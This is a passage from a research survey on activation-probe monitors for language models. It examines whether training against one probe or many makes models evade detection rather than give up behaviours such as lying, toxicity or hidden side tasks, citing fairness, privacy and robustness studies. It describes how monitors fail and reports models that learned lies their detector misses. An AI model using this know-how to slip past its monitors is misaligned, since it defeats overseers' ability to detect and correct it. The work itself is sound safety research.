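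However, the figures overstate how much evasion has to raise a model's loss. Three of the four Pythia models ended up worse than the frequency predictor. A model that had lost only grammatical information should still be able to use token frequencies, so part of the damage probably comes from giving the layers inputs unlike any they received in training. The damage also depends on the eraser. SAL, an earlier method that makes part of speech equally unreadable to linear probes, raised LLaMA 7B's loss to 3.24 instead of 1.73. Training would let the layers adapt to the missing information, or learn to encode it nonlinearly, so the least damaging evasion could raise loss by much less than 1.73 − 0.69 = 1.04 bits per byte.

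Part of speech also helps to predict almost every word, while a model has no occasion to deceive anyone in most text. Belrose and colleagues want to see scrubbing tested on much narrower concepts. Scrubbing such a concept would probably raise the average loss far less, although it could still greatly reduce performance on the tasks where the behaviour earns reward.

### A monitor that reads six layers

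Hollinsworth and colleagues provide a current example of a multi-layer design. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, half of which end with an answer that contradicts something established earlier in the transcript. The probes read activations at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth, which are layers 18, 25, 33, 40, 48 and 54 in a 60-layer version of Qwen3.5.

The simplest version fits a separate linear probe at each depth:

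s_ℓ(x) = w_ℓ·x_ℓ / κ_ℓ + b_ℓ

where κ_ℓ is a typical length for activations at that layer, so that layers with longer activations do not need smaller weights. A second version uses the small network with 256 hidden units at each depth instead.

To check an agent's latest action, the monitor appends a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and runs the model twice, once with the answer "No." already filled in and once with "Yes.". If the agent has been pursuing a hidden side task, "No." is the lie. The monitor's score averages the difference over the six depths:

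(1/6) Σ_ℓ [ σ(s_ℓ(x_no)) − σ(s_ℓ(x_yes)) ]

The rule would drop any layer whose probe had a training loss of 0.6 or more, since a constant guess gives a loss of about 0.69. All six layers passed for every model, and the highest loss was 0.51.

If training shifts all activations by a constant, s_ℓ(x_no) and s_ℓ(x_yes) change equally, so the difference between the raw scores stays the same. But the monitor applies a sigmoid before subtracting, and a shift can shrink the difference between the resulting probabilities. With raw scores of 2 and −2, that difference is 0.76, but it falls to 0.02 if both scores drop by 6. A monitor that subtracted the raw scores would not be affected by such shifts, though training could still make it fail by moving the two activations closer together.

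Two other designs read the six layers jointly. The first joins the six activations at each token, projects them to 64 dimensions, and classifies the transcript from the average of these projections and how they vary together across tokens. The second is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers. The table shows how many steps each design caught in SHADE-Arena once an agent had started its side task, with the threshold set to flag 1% of innocent steps. Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra are large open-weight models.

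| Design | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at each layer, averaged | 16.4% | 45.6% |
| Small network at each layer, averaged | 30.5% | 39.2% |
| Joined and projected activations | 64.5% | 29.1% |
| Small transformer | 61.2% | 29.9% |

Reading the layers jointly helped greatly on Kimi K3 and hurt on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The comparison does not show how much reading several layers helps, because all four designs read the same six layers and the joint designs also read more tokens.

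*Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* offers a more direct comparison, across 12 models with 0.5 to 176 billion parameters. Combining probes from several layers improved AUROC by 29% on a test of deception about insider trading and by 78% on another called Harm-Pressure Knowledge. AUROC cannot exceed 1.0, so a relative gain of 78% means the single-layer probe started at 0.56 or lower, close to guessing. (If the gain is in percentage points, the probe started at 0.22 or lower and ranked most pairs in the wrong order.) The best layer varied between models and tasks, so much of the benefit may come from not having to pick one layer in advance.

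Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the language models' weights fixed while they fitted their probes, so their results measure detection without training pressure. Averaging probes from several layers can help on ordinary data because the probes can make different mistakes, but they can still fail together when training optimizes against all of them.

### Layer readouts in image classifiers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, tested this under a different kind of pressure, using small changes to images that make a classifier err. They fitted a linear readout to each intermediate layer of an object-recognition network. They first altered images so that the network's final layer misclassified them. The readouts at most other layers were only slightly less accurate than before, and the wrong class gained probability only in the last few layers. Altering images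 to fool an early or middle layer also affected mainly the layers near it. They described a rough split into early, middle and late layers, where errors in one group mostly did not carry over to the others.

They then combined the readouts into one classifier. In a plain average, one layer with an extreme wrong score can outweigh the rest, so their rule rescales the scores to keep any single layer or class from dominating, then uses the third-highest score for each class. (The six-layer monitor instead limits extreme scores with a sigmoid, which keeps each layer's contribution between −1/6 and 1/6.) The full system also feeds the network several blurred and noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the copies alone gave about 40% accuracy on altered images, combining layers added about 10 percentage points, and combining three such systems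 added about 20 more.

Later tests found much less robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) used the released code, which gives a single system instead of three. In all the tests, each pixel value could change by at most 8/255 of its range. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

| Accuracy on altered images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
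|---|---|---|
| Original claim, three systems combined | 72% | 48% |
| Released system, original tests | 62% | 48% |
| Released system, stronger tests | 11% | 14% |

The system's randomness and its rule for combining layers had made weaknesses hard for the original tests to find. The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that a programming error had allowed changes up to 20 times the limit. In a preliminary test within the limit, Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the system that reads all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues fixed the error, and the table gives their corrected figures.

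An ordinary ensemble of ten networks had an accuracy of about 0% at this limit, so the system kept some robustness, though not necessarily because of its layers. The original observation about layers still holds when a change targets one layer, but a change that targets the whole combination can exploit weaknesses the layers share. Gradient pressure against a multi-layer monitor targets the whole combination, and it has more freedom than a change to an image because it can alter the layers themselves.

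*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) also combines intermediate layers. It describes how an altered image's features drift gradually from the correct class to the wrong one as they pass through the network. Its method leaves out the last few layers and takes an equal vote among the intermediate layers that were most accurate on altered images. Those layers may be reliable only because the images were altered to change the final output, so alterations aimed at the vote could mislead them too.

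*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that combine several image encoders, which are separate networks that turn a picture into vectors for the language model. Every combination it tested was only about as robust as its weakest encoder. All the encoders feed into one answer, so corrupting the weakest can be enough to corrupt the answer. A monitor that fires when any layer's probe fires doesn't have this weakness, because evading it requires keeping every probe from firing, including the one that is hardest to evade.

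## Ensembles of classifiers as opponents during training

The oldest direct evidence on gradient pressure from several classifiers at once comes from research on fairness and privacy. For example, to make a hiring model ignore applicants' gender, researchers train it alongside a second classifier, the opponent, that learns to predict gender from the model's internal representation. The model learns its own task while also learning to make the opponent fail. Researchers call this adversarial removal.

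### Gradient reversal

Let h be the encoder, the part of the model that turns a text x into a vector h(x). A classifier c uses the vector to predict the label y of the main task, and the opponent a uses it to predict the protected attribute z. Training has two objectives:

min over h and c: L(c(h(x)), y) − λ L(a(h(x)), z)

min over a: L(a(h(x)), z)

The opponent's loss appears in both with opposite signs, and λ sets how much it counts for the encoder.

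Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, found a way to pursue both objectives in one ordinary training run. They wanted image classifiers that would work on real photographs after training on synthetic ones, so their opponent predicted which of the two sources an image came from. Between the encoder and the opponent they placed a gradient-reversal layer R. It leaves the vector unchanged on the way forward, and multiplies the derivative by −λ on the way back:

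R(h) = h, but dR/dh = −λI

No real function satisfies both equations, but the layer is easy to program. The ordinary derivative trains the opponent to improve, and the reversed derivative trains the encoder to make the opponent perform worse.

Adversarial removal differs from training against a frozen monitor in two ways. First, the opponent keeps learning, so a change that defeats it may no longer do so a hundred steps later. Second, adversarial removal aims to erase information, whereas a monitor's developer wants the behaviour to disappear and the information to stay readable.

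The strength of the pressure differs too. For an example with z = 1, the reversed loss pushes the representation against the opponent's weights w with a force proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the opponent gives to the correct answer. The force is therefore 99 times stronger when the opponent is 99% sure of the wrong answer than when it is 99% sure of the right one. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) identifies this as a flaw, because the encoder gets the weakest signal when the attribute is easiest to read. In its experiments on language models, gradient reversal worked less well than alternating between training the classifier and training the model. The reversed loss also keeps pushing after the opponent has failed, unlike a frozen monitor's penalty.

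### A failing opponent and a successful newcomer

An opponent's failure can prove that its input contains no information about the attribute z. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) considers an opponent that predicts z as well as its input allows. If its loss is still no lower than the entropy of z, which is the loss from always guessing the base rates, then the input is independent of z, since any dependence would let the best predictor do better. If the opponent is linear, the same reasoning shows only that z is linearly guarded. The opponent must also be the best possible one for the final encoder, which is hard to ensure because the encoder keeps changing during training.

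In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a small recurrent network on about 166,000 tweets to predict whether each had originally contained a happy or a sad emoji. The opponent predicted the race of each tweet's author, which the dataset infers from location and wording. They balanced the data so that guessing would be right 50% of the time on both tasks. After training, they froze the encoder and fitted a new classifier, with the same design as the opponent, to its vectors for the same tweets.

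When the model was trained without an opponent, a new classifier predicted race with 64.5% accuracy. When it was trained with one, a new classifier still reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The opponent's own accuracy stayed near chance throughout training and was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data, which by itself would suggest that the information about race had been completely removed. When the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, the opponents' accuracy was again near 50%, but new classifiers predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and age with 57.3%.

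Elazar and Goldberg found that information about race survived even in the encoder's representations of the tweets it was trained on. They fitted new classifiers to 90% of those tweets and tested them on the rest, and accuracy was between 58.1% and 64.3%. This ruled out the explanation that the encoder had overfitted, hiding race only in its training tweets.

### How an opponent can stay at chance

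A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose the representation contains one informative number, equal to g for one group and −g for the other, and the opponent multiplies it by a weight w. When wg is small, the opponent's logistic loss is about log 2 − wg/2. Training the opponent therefore raises w at a rate proportional to g, and the reversed gradient lowers g at a rate proportional to w. With both rates set to one,

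dw/dt = g and dg/dt = −w

Starting from g = 1 and w = 0, the solution is g = cos t and w = sin t. The product wg is positive half the time and negative the other half, so on average the opponent does no better than chance. But the two groups differ at almost every moment, so a new classifier fitted to the frozen encoder can separate them perfectly using only the current sign of g.

Real encoders are far more complicated, but *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) warns that adversarial training can settle into cycles of this kind however large the opponent is. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) describes another possibility, in which the encoder and opponent get stuck in a local minimum where the opponent predicts the attribute poorly but a classifier trained afterwards predicts it easily.

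Information about an attribute can also remain in a representation at a scale too small for a classifier to learn from. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), a new classifier with the opponent's design could not predict the attribute at all from the raw vectors, but the same design succeeded after each entry was rescaled to a standard spread. For example, if an entry is 0.001 for one group and −0.001 for the other, a classifier that starts with ordinary weights learns almost nothing from the difference, but rescaling turns the values into 1 and −1. A failed attempt to fit a new classifier is therefore only weak evidence that the information was removed.

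Some of the information about race that survives training may come from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg compared tweets that nearly all of ten new classifiers got right with tweets that split them evenly. Words found only in the first group were less frequent in the training data, which suggests that training included too few updates on them to remove their association with race.

### From one opponent to five

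Elazar and Goldberg then trained against several opponents at once, identical except for their random starting weights. They hoped each would focus on a different aspect of the representation. The table gives the accuracy of a new classifier in percentage points above 50. In the unbalanced data, one racial group wrote most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones, but Elazar and Goldberg still fitted and tested the new classifier on balanced data.

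| Opponents | Race | Race, unbalanced data | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 23.5 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 17.9 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

In every column, five opponents left less information than one, but only gender shows a steady decline as opponents are added. In the other three columns, two opponents left more information than one did, and on the unbalanced data they left almost as much as no opponents did. With about 10,000 test tweets, sampling error is around half a percentage point, and training outcomes also vary, so the drop from 6.0 to 4.8 is weak evidence by itself.

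The design also doesn't separate the number of opponents from their combined weight. Elazar and Goldberg summed the opponents' losses, so five opponents can affect the encoder up to five times as strongly as one. For race, the extra weight does not explain the improvement. A single opponent with 1.5 to 3 times the usual weight left 7.3 to 10.2 points, more than the standard opponent did, and with five times the weight the encoder never learned the sentiment task. For age, a single opponent with five times the weight left only 3.2 points, less than the ensemble of five did.

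Making a single opponent larger was no more reliable. The standard opponent had 300 hidden units. Opponents with 500 to 8,000 units did no better for race, and on the unbalanced data they left 13.8 to 19.4 points, compared with 10.6 for the standard one. The largest of these did best for gender, leaving 5.4 points. For age, an opponent with 500 units reduced the figure to 4.3 points, but one with 5,000 units left 10.2, slightly more than training with no opponent.

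More opponents also made training less stable. With five, accuracy on the main task stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the main task could not be learned. The simplified case behaves similarly. If k opponents read the same number g, all their weights change at the same rate, so only the total weight W matters:

dW/dt = kg and dg/dt = −W

The swings in g are as large as before but √k times faster. Real training takes steps of finite size η, and each simultaneous step enlarges the swings by a factor of √(1 + kη²). Opponents that all learn the same thing therefore add instability without removing anything more.

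These experiments are relevant to the premise that a model loses more by evading many readings than by giving up the behaviour. On the balanced data, sentiment accuracy was 64.7% with one opponent and 63.8% with five, so the four extra opponents lowered it by only 0.9 percentage points. On the unbalanced data, where race helps to predict sentiment, it fell from 76.8% to 71.5%. The accuracy lost by training against several opponents seems to depend heavily on how useful the attribute is for the task. However, accuracy on the unbalanced data did not fall steadily as opponents were added. Two opponents reduced it to 70.6%, lower than five did, and left far more information about race.

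Much of the apparent leakage of gender and age probably consisted of correlations peculiar to one sample of tweets. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, a follow-up that Elazar co-wrote, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) tested the new classifiers on authors and kinds of text not used to fit them. After adversarial training, accuracy on tweets by other authors in the same collection was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On most other collections, accuracy was close to chance whether or not the encoder had been trained against an opponent. Barrett and colleagues did not retest the race data.

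### Opponents that must differ

Random starting weights are a weak way to make opponents different. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, argue that such opponents tend to learn similar features, so that the ensemble behaves like a single opponent. They added a penalty for every pair of opponents i and j:

λ_diff ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖²

Here Hᵢ contains the hidden features that opponent i computes, with one row per tweet, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose one opponent's feature has the values (1, −1, 1, −1) on four tweets. If another opponent has the same feature, the dot product is 4, which adds 16 to the penalty. If its feature is (1, 1, −1, −1) instead, the dot product is zero and adds nothing.

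This orthogonality differs from that of perpendicular probe directions because it depends on how the features vary across the data. It also conflicts with accuracy. Two features that both equal 1 for one group and −1 for the other are perfect detectors, but they incur the largest penalty for features of that size. Features that respond to different tweets incur none, so the penalty favours specialised features. Han and colleagues found that too large a λ_diff prevented the opponents from learning their task and worsened the results.

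They tested the method on tweets in which race and sentiment were correlated, using a large, frozen pretrained encoder with two trainable layers on top. The table gives averages over ten runs, in percent, with standard deviations for the gaps. Each gap is the difference between the two racial groups in how often the model correctly classifies tweets of one sentiment. The last two columns give the accuracy with which a new linear classifier predicts race from the final hidden layer and from the model's output.

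| Training | Gap in true positives | Gap in true negatives | Race from hidden layer | Race from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opponent | 31.8 ± 0.3 | 48.4 ± 0.3 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One opponent | 13.0 ± 3.8 | 28.6 ± 3.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Plain ensemble of three | 12.0 ± 3.5 | 31.8 ± 3.2 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Diverse ensemble | 8.4 ± 1.8 | 24.7 ± 2.1 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

The plain ensemble was no better than one opponent overall. Han and colleagues averaged the opponents' losses instead of adding them, and in the simplified case an average of identical opponents acts exactly like one. The diverse ensemble narrowed both gaps and varied less between runs, without reducing sentiment accuracy. Using more than three opponents made little difference.

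However, diversity among the opponents removed almost none of the information about race from the hidden layer. A linear classifier could still predict race from that layer with 84.5% accuracy, about one point lower than for a model trained with no opponent. Han and colleagues attribute this partly to the frozen encoder, which training against the opponents could not change.

Better tuning may also shrink the advantage of diversity. *fairlib* (2022), which describes a software library for comparing fairness methods, retuned both the single opponent and the diverse ensemble and improved on their published results. After this tuning, nearly all the methods it compared performed about equally well on these tweets, but INLP was substantially worse.

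### Replacing opponents during training

The opponent being targeted can also change during training. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) trained a filter for home cameras to hide people's identities while keeping their actions recognisable. Training used up to 18 opponents, and each update targeted only the most confident one, much as the any-probe rule depends only on the highest score. The filter was rewarded for making opponents uncertain rather than wrong, which removes the incentive to push them past uncertainty into error. A longer follow-up, *Privacy-Preserving Deep Action Recognition* (2019), found this objective more stable than gradient reversal, which was unstable on the task.

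In some runs they reset the opponents to random weights every 100 steps, then froze the filter until the opponents were strong again before resuming its training. To test each filter, they trained ten new image classifiers on its output and recorded the accuracy of the best one. The classifiers had to tell apart 13 pairs of actors. On unfiltered video, a classifier identified the actors with over 98% accuracy.

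| Opponents | Best new classifier, no restarts | Best new classifier, with restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 72.4% | 57.9% |
| 4 | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 47.7% |
| 12 | 69.8% | 57.8% |
| 16 | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| 18 | 64.2% | 50.6% |

(The paper's text gives 41.8% for 18 opponents with restarts, but its detailed results include a classifier that reached 50.6%.)

Training against one opponent with restarts hid identity better than training against 18 without them. Adding opponents also helped, though unevenly, and action recognition stayed near 82% with either one opponent or 18. In the simplified case, a restart lets w catch up with the current sign of g before the encoder moves again, so the encoder's next move reduces the difference between the groups. But restarts do not help reliably. Elazar and Goldberg also reset their opponent's weights at intervals but saw no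 improvement, possibly because they did not freeze the encoder while the opponent recovered. Wu and colleagues gained much less on a second video task, which had 17 private attributes. The best new classifier's average precision fell from 66.7% with one opponent and no restarts to 62.1% with four restarted opponents.

### Readable information and changed behaviour

An opponent can fail even though the model still encodes the information the opponent was trained to detect. Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT models to predict professions from biographies, with a gradient-reversal layer between BERT and a single opponent that classified gender. The opponents ended near chance, but new classifiers recovered gender with 99.57% accuracy when the opponent had been a small neural network and 99.23% when it had been linear, compared with 96.89% without any opponent.

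The model's behaviour did not improve either. The typical difference between men and women in how often the model recognised their profession was 0.128 and 0.124 with the two opponents, and 0.123 without one. Accuracy on professions fell by only about 0.2 percentage points. The model evaded the opponents even though they kept learning, so a frozen probe should be even easier to evade.

Han and colleagues' models changed in the opposite way. Race could still be read from the hidden layer almost as well as before, but the models' decisions depended on it much less. Being able to read information from a hidden layer is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour based on that information has survived.

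For a developer building a monitor, the number of classifiers seems to matter less than whether they learn different things. In the tweet experiments, five opponents removed somewhat more information than one, but the clearest improvements came from opponents that had to differ from each other or that researchers replaced. None of these studies used frozen probes, which would probably remove less information than opponents that keep learning.

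Simai and colleagues still describe adversarial erasure as often incomplete. In fairness research, the information that remains is a failure, because anyone with access to the representation can fit a classifier and recover the attribute. For a developer who suspects evasion, that information is useful, since a new probe may detect what the old ones no longer can.

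## Language models trained with one probe or ten in the objective

The fourth premise is that once a monitor reads enough directions, evading it is harder for a model than giving up the behaviour. Wehner and Fritz tested this directly by training copies of the language model Gemma-3-1B against one toxicity probe or ten, under gradient pressure and again with preference training. They measured the toxicity of the models' outputs with a separate text classifier.

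### One probe or ten in the loss

Each gradient-pressure run fine-tuned the model for one pass over 10,000 toxic internet comments. Plain fine-tuning raised the model's share of toxic responses to 100 held-out prompts from 0.22 to 0.38. The other runs added the penalty λ·p(x), with λ = 1 and frozen probes at layer 20. Perplexity in the table measures how badly a model predicts held-out toxic comments, so lower is better.

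| Training | Toxicity rate | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 33.28 |
| Penalty from one probe | 0.35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 33.45 |
| Penalty from ten probes | 0.35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 33.57 |

Ten probes reduced toxicity no more than one did, but the test could have missed a sizeable difference. A rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of

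√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.35 × 0.65/100) ≈ 0.048

and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 0.068. The 95% interval for the difference between one probe and ten therefore runs from −0.13 to 0.13. The fall from 0.38 to 0.35 is less than half a standard error, so the results don't even establish that the penalty reduced toxicity. Detecting a true difference of 0.03 reliably would take about 4,000 prompts per model. All the models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt could be more precise, but Wehner and Fritz report only the totals. They also ran each condition with a single random seed, which leaves the variation between training runs unmeasured.

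The perplexities are more direct evidence about E(k), the amount by which evasion worsens the rest of the training objective. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average prediction loss, which was 0.005 higher with one probe than with plain fine-tuning, and 0.009 higher with ten. However the model responded to the penalty, its text prediction barely worsened, even with ten probes.

The penalty also could make the model's own responses less toxic only as a side effect. The comments in the training data are fixed, so the model could lower p(x) only by representing the same comments differently, while the ordinary loss still trained it to predict them. Wehner and Fritz interpret the lower AUROC of the training probes as partial evasion. If they computed it on the same 100 responses, the AUROC of 0.942 has a standard error of about 0.03, so that drop could be noise too.

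### Averaging the probes or cycling through them

In the ten-probe run, each probe supplied the penalty for a stretch of training before the next took over. Wehner and Fritz chose this rule after comparing it with averaging the ten probabilities and with picking one probe at random for each batch of training text. The table gives the toxicity rates for four penalty strengths. Without a penalty, the rate in this experiment was 0.40.

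| Rule | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 | λ = 1000 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.388 |
| One at random | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.393 |
| Taking turns | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.348 |

They concluded that taking turns works best. There is little reason to expect a large difference, however. Averaging pushes each activation against

(λ/10) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) wᵢ

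at every step, where pᵢ is the probability from probe i and wᵢ is its weight vector. Taking turns pushes against λpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)wᵢ for one probe at a time. If the model changes little during a full cycle, the average push over that cycle is the same. The observed gap of 0.04 between the means is only 1.2 standard errors, treating each mean as a rate over 400 independent responses.

Making the penalty a thousand times stronger had no consistent effect either, perhaps because a frozen probe exerts almost no pressure once its score is low.

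### Sixteen probes, frozen or updated

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports a larger test under gradient pressure. The researchers had Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B that does not refuse requests generate answers, and penalised the activations behind those answers at one layer. They compared a single linear probe with a group of 16 non-linear probes that flags an answer if any of them fires. Another loss term limited how far each model's predictions could drift from the original model's on ordinary requests.

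The researchers froze the probes in some runs. In others, they updated the probes on the model's current activations after every training step, or discarded them and fitted new ones. The table gives the average harmfulness of answers to 40 dangerous requests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Probes in the objective | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 1, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 |
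| 16, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 1, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 16, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1, replaced at every step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16, replaced at every step | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Frozen probes failed whether the objective included one or several. Their penalty fell to zero while the models kept giving harmful answers, so sixteen frozen probes did not make evasion harder than giving up the behaviour. Updating the probes mattered far more than adding more of them, much as restarting the opponents did in the video privacy experiments. If training shifts all activations in one direction, an updated probe adjusts its threshold to match, so the shift no longer lowers the penalty.

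With updated probes, 16 did better than one in both models. But these groups differ in probe design as well as number, and the loss adds up the penalties from all the probes, so 16 can also put more pressure on the model. A separate series on Mistral kept the non-linear design and varied only the number of probes, from 1 to 64. The trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability overlapped, and only 64 probes did slightly better than the rest.

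Training against several probes per layer appeared to improve honesty more than training against one. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against updated probes at 16 layers and tested whether it contradicted its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with a group of them per layer. The difference of 0.12 is about 1.8 standard errors on 100 prompts, and it is less certain because the researchers used the same prompts to choose the best-scoring step of each run.

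Models could score low on harmfulness without learning to refuse. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the answers from the selected models with updated probes. In many answers, the model reinterpreted the request as a harmless one, and a large share of answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The drop in harmfulness was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness score of the Llama model trained against 16 updated probes from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama model, which has ordinary safety training, reached only 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

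### How a reward works without a derivative

Reward pressure works differently, as the derivative of the expected reward makes clear. Let π_θ(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes the output y, and let h_θ(y) be the activation it computes while doing so. If the reward is the negative of the monitor's score, R_θ(y) = −s(h_θ(y)), the expected reward is

J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y) R_θ(y)

Both factors depend on the weights. The product rule, together with the identity ∇π = π∇log π, gives

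∇J = E[ R_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) ] + E[ ∇R_θ(y) ]

The output term, which contains ∇log π, changes which outputs the model produces. The activation term, which contains ∇R, changes the activations behind a given output, and only it requires a derivative through the monitor. Policy-gradient methods, the usual way to train on rewards, treat each reward as a fixed number and keep only the output term. The penalty on fixed comments used only the activation term. If the monitor reads a frozen copy of the model, R does not depend on θ, so the activation term is zero.

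The output term can still favour evasion, because it reinforces any output that scores lower than average, for whatever reason. Suppose a model chooses among three responses, each with its own adjustable preference, and probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those preferences. The derivative of J with respect to the preference for response i is

π_i (s̄ − s_i)

where s_i is its score and s̄ is the average score. Let one probe score the responses 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, and let another score them 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8.

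| Response | Probability | Push, first probe alone | Push, average of both | Push, higher of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.12 |
| Toxic, both probes detect it | 0.6 | −0.18 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| Toxic, first probe misses it | 0.2 | +0.08 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

With one probe, training reinforces the toxic response that the probe misses almost as strongly as it reinforces the harmless one. Adding the other probe weakens or reverses this reinforcement, but only because it catches what the first probe misses. If both probes scored that response 0.2, the reinforcement would stay at +0.08. Under reward pressure, extra probes are therefore useful to the extent that they make different mistakes, and the angle between their directions matters only insofar as it affects which mistakes they make.

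An early use of probe scores did without training the language model altogether. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a probe for sycophancy inside a reward model, a separate network that rates answers. They subtracted the probe's score from the rating:

R̂ = R − λS

They then had a language model write up to 32 comments on a poem and kept the one with the highest adjusted rating. Choosing from more comments made the feedback depend less on whether the user liked the poem, whereas it depended more on this when they used the original rating instead. Since the language model's weights never changed, the experiment shows that the probe's score was a useful guide among ordinary outputs, but not that it would remain useful during training.

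### Preference pairs ranked by one probe or ten

For preference training, Wehner and Fritz used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. Each update moves the weights along

c (∇log π_θ(y⁺) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻))

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one and c is a positive weight. The probes only ranked the original model's responses to 10,000 prompts, and they did so before training began. In the ten-probe run, the ranking used the average of the ten probabilities. A comparison run ranked the responses with the text classifier that also measured toxicity at the end.

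| What ranked the responses | Toxicity rate | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | – | 0.866 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.977 | 0.938 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.987 | 0.994 |

The original model's rate was 0.23, so every version became less toxic. The drops to 0.14 and 0.15 are 1.7 and 1.4 standard errors, which is stronger evidence than anything in the gradient-pressure runs but still modest. There is again no sign that behaviour differs between one probe and ten, since the gap is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.05.

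Detection after training did improve with ten probes. Held-out AUROC was 0.994, compared with 0.938 for one probe, which Wehner and Fritz describe as a 90% reduction in error, and refitted probes showed a similar gap. They still conclude that probe diversity brings minimal practical benefit, because a developer can refit the probes. Their preference-training results fit this conclusion poorly because, if the figures are accurate, training with ten probes left toxicity considerably easier to detect, even for a developer who refits.

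The figures may not be precise enough to support either conclusion. If the AUROCs come from the same 100 prompts, only 14 or 15 of the responses were toxic. By a standard approximation, the 0.938 AUROC would then have a standard error of about 0.05, which is nearly as large as the gap.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training preserves the probes' signal because the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected responses. A simpler explanation may be that the rankings were complete before training started, so the model could not gain from changing its activations. But this was also true when the text classifier ranked the responses, and that run had the lowest held-out AUROC. Neither explanation accounts for all three results, and with only one seed, the differences may be due to chance.

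### When a lie detector leads to honesty

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions whose answers it could check against information in its instructions. Simulated labellers preferred a lie to the truth unless a linear probe had flagged the lie. An undetected lie received a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

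If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, and the model cannot tell which ones, a lie is worth on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This exceeds the value of the truth only when t is below one third. But when they trained models with GRPO, the models lied in over 85% of their answers whenever the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the dataset. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that reinforces each sampled answer according to how it compares with other answers to the same question. The most likely reason for the lying is that the models learned to write the kinds of lies that the detector misses. One model trained with a detector that caught 57% of lies lied in 93% of its answers, nearly all of which scored below the detector's threshold.

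The detector read the original model's activations and influenced training only through the labels, so the models evaded it by changing what they wrote. Many of the lies still scored higher than truthful answers, and a lower threshold would have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave identify three conditions that favour honesty:

- A detector that catches more lies. With one that caught 95%, a GRPO-trained model lied in 8% of its answers.
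- Less exploration. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of their answers at realistic detection rates, probably because they learned from fixed pairs and never found out which of their own lies would pass.
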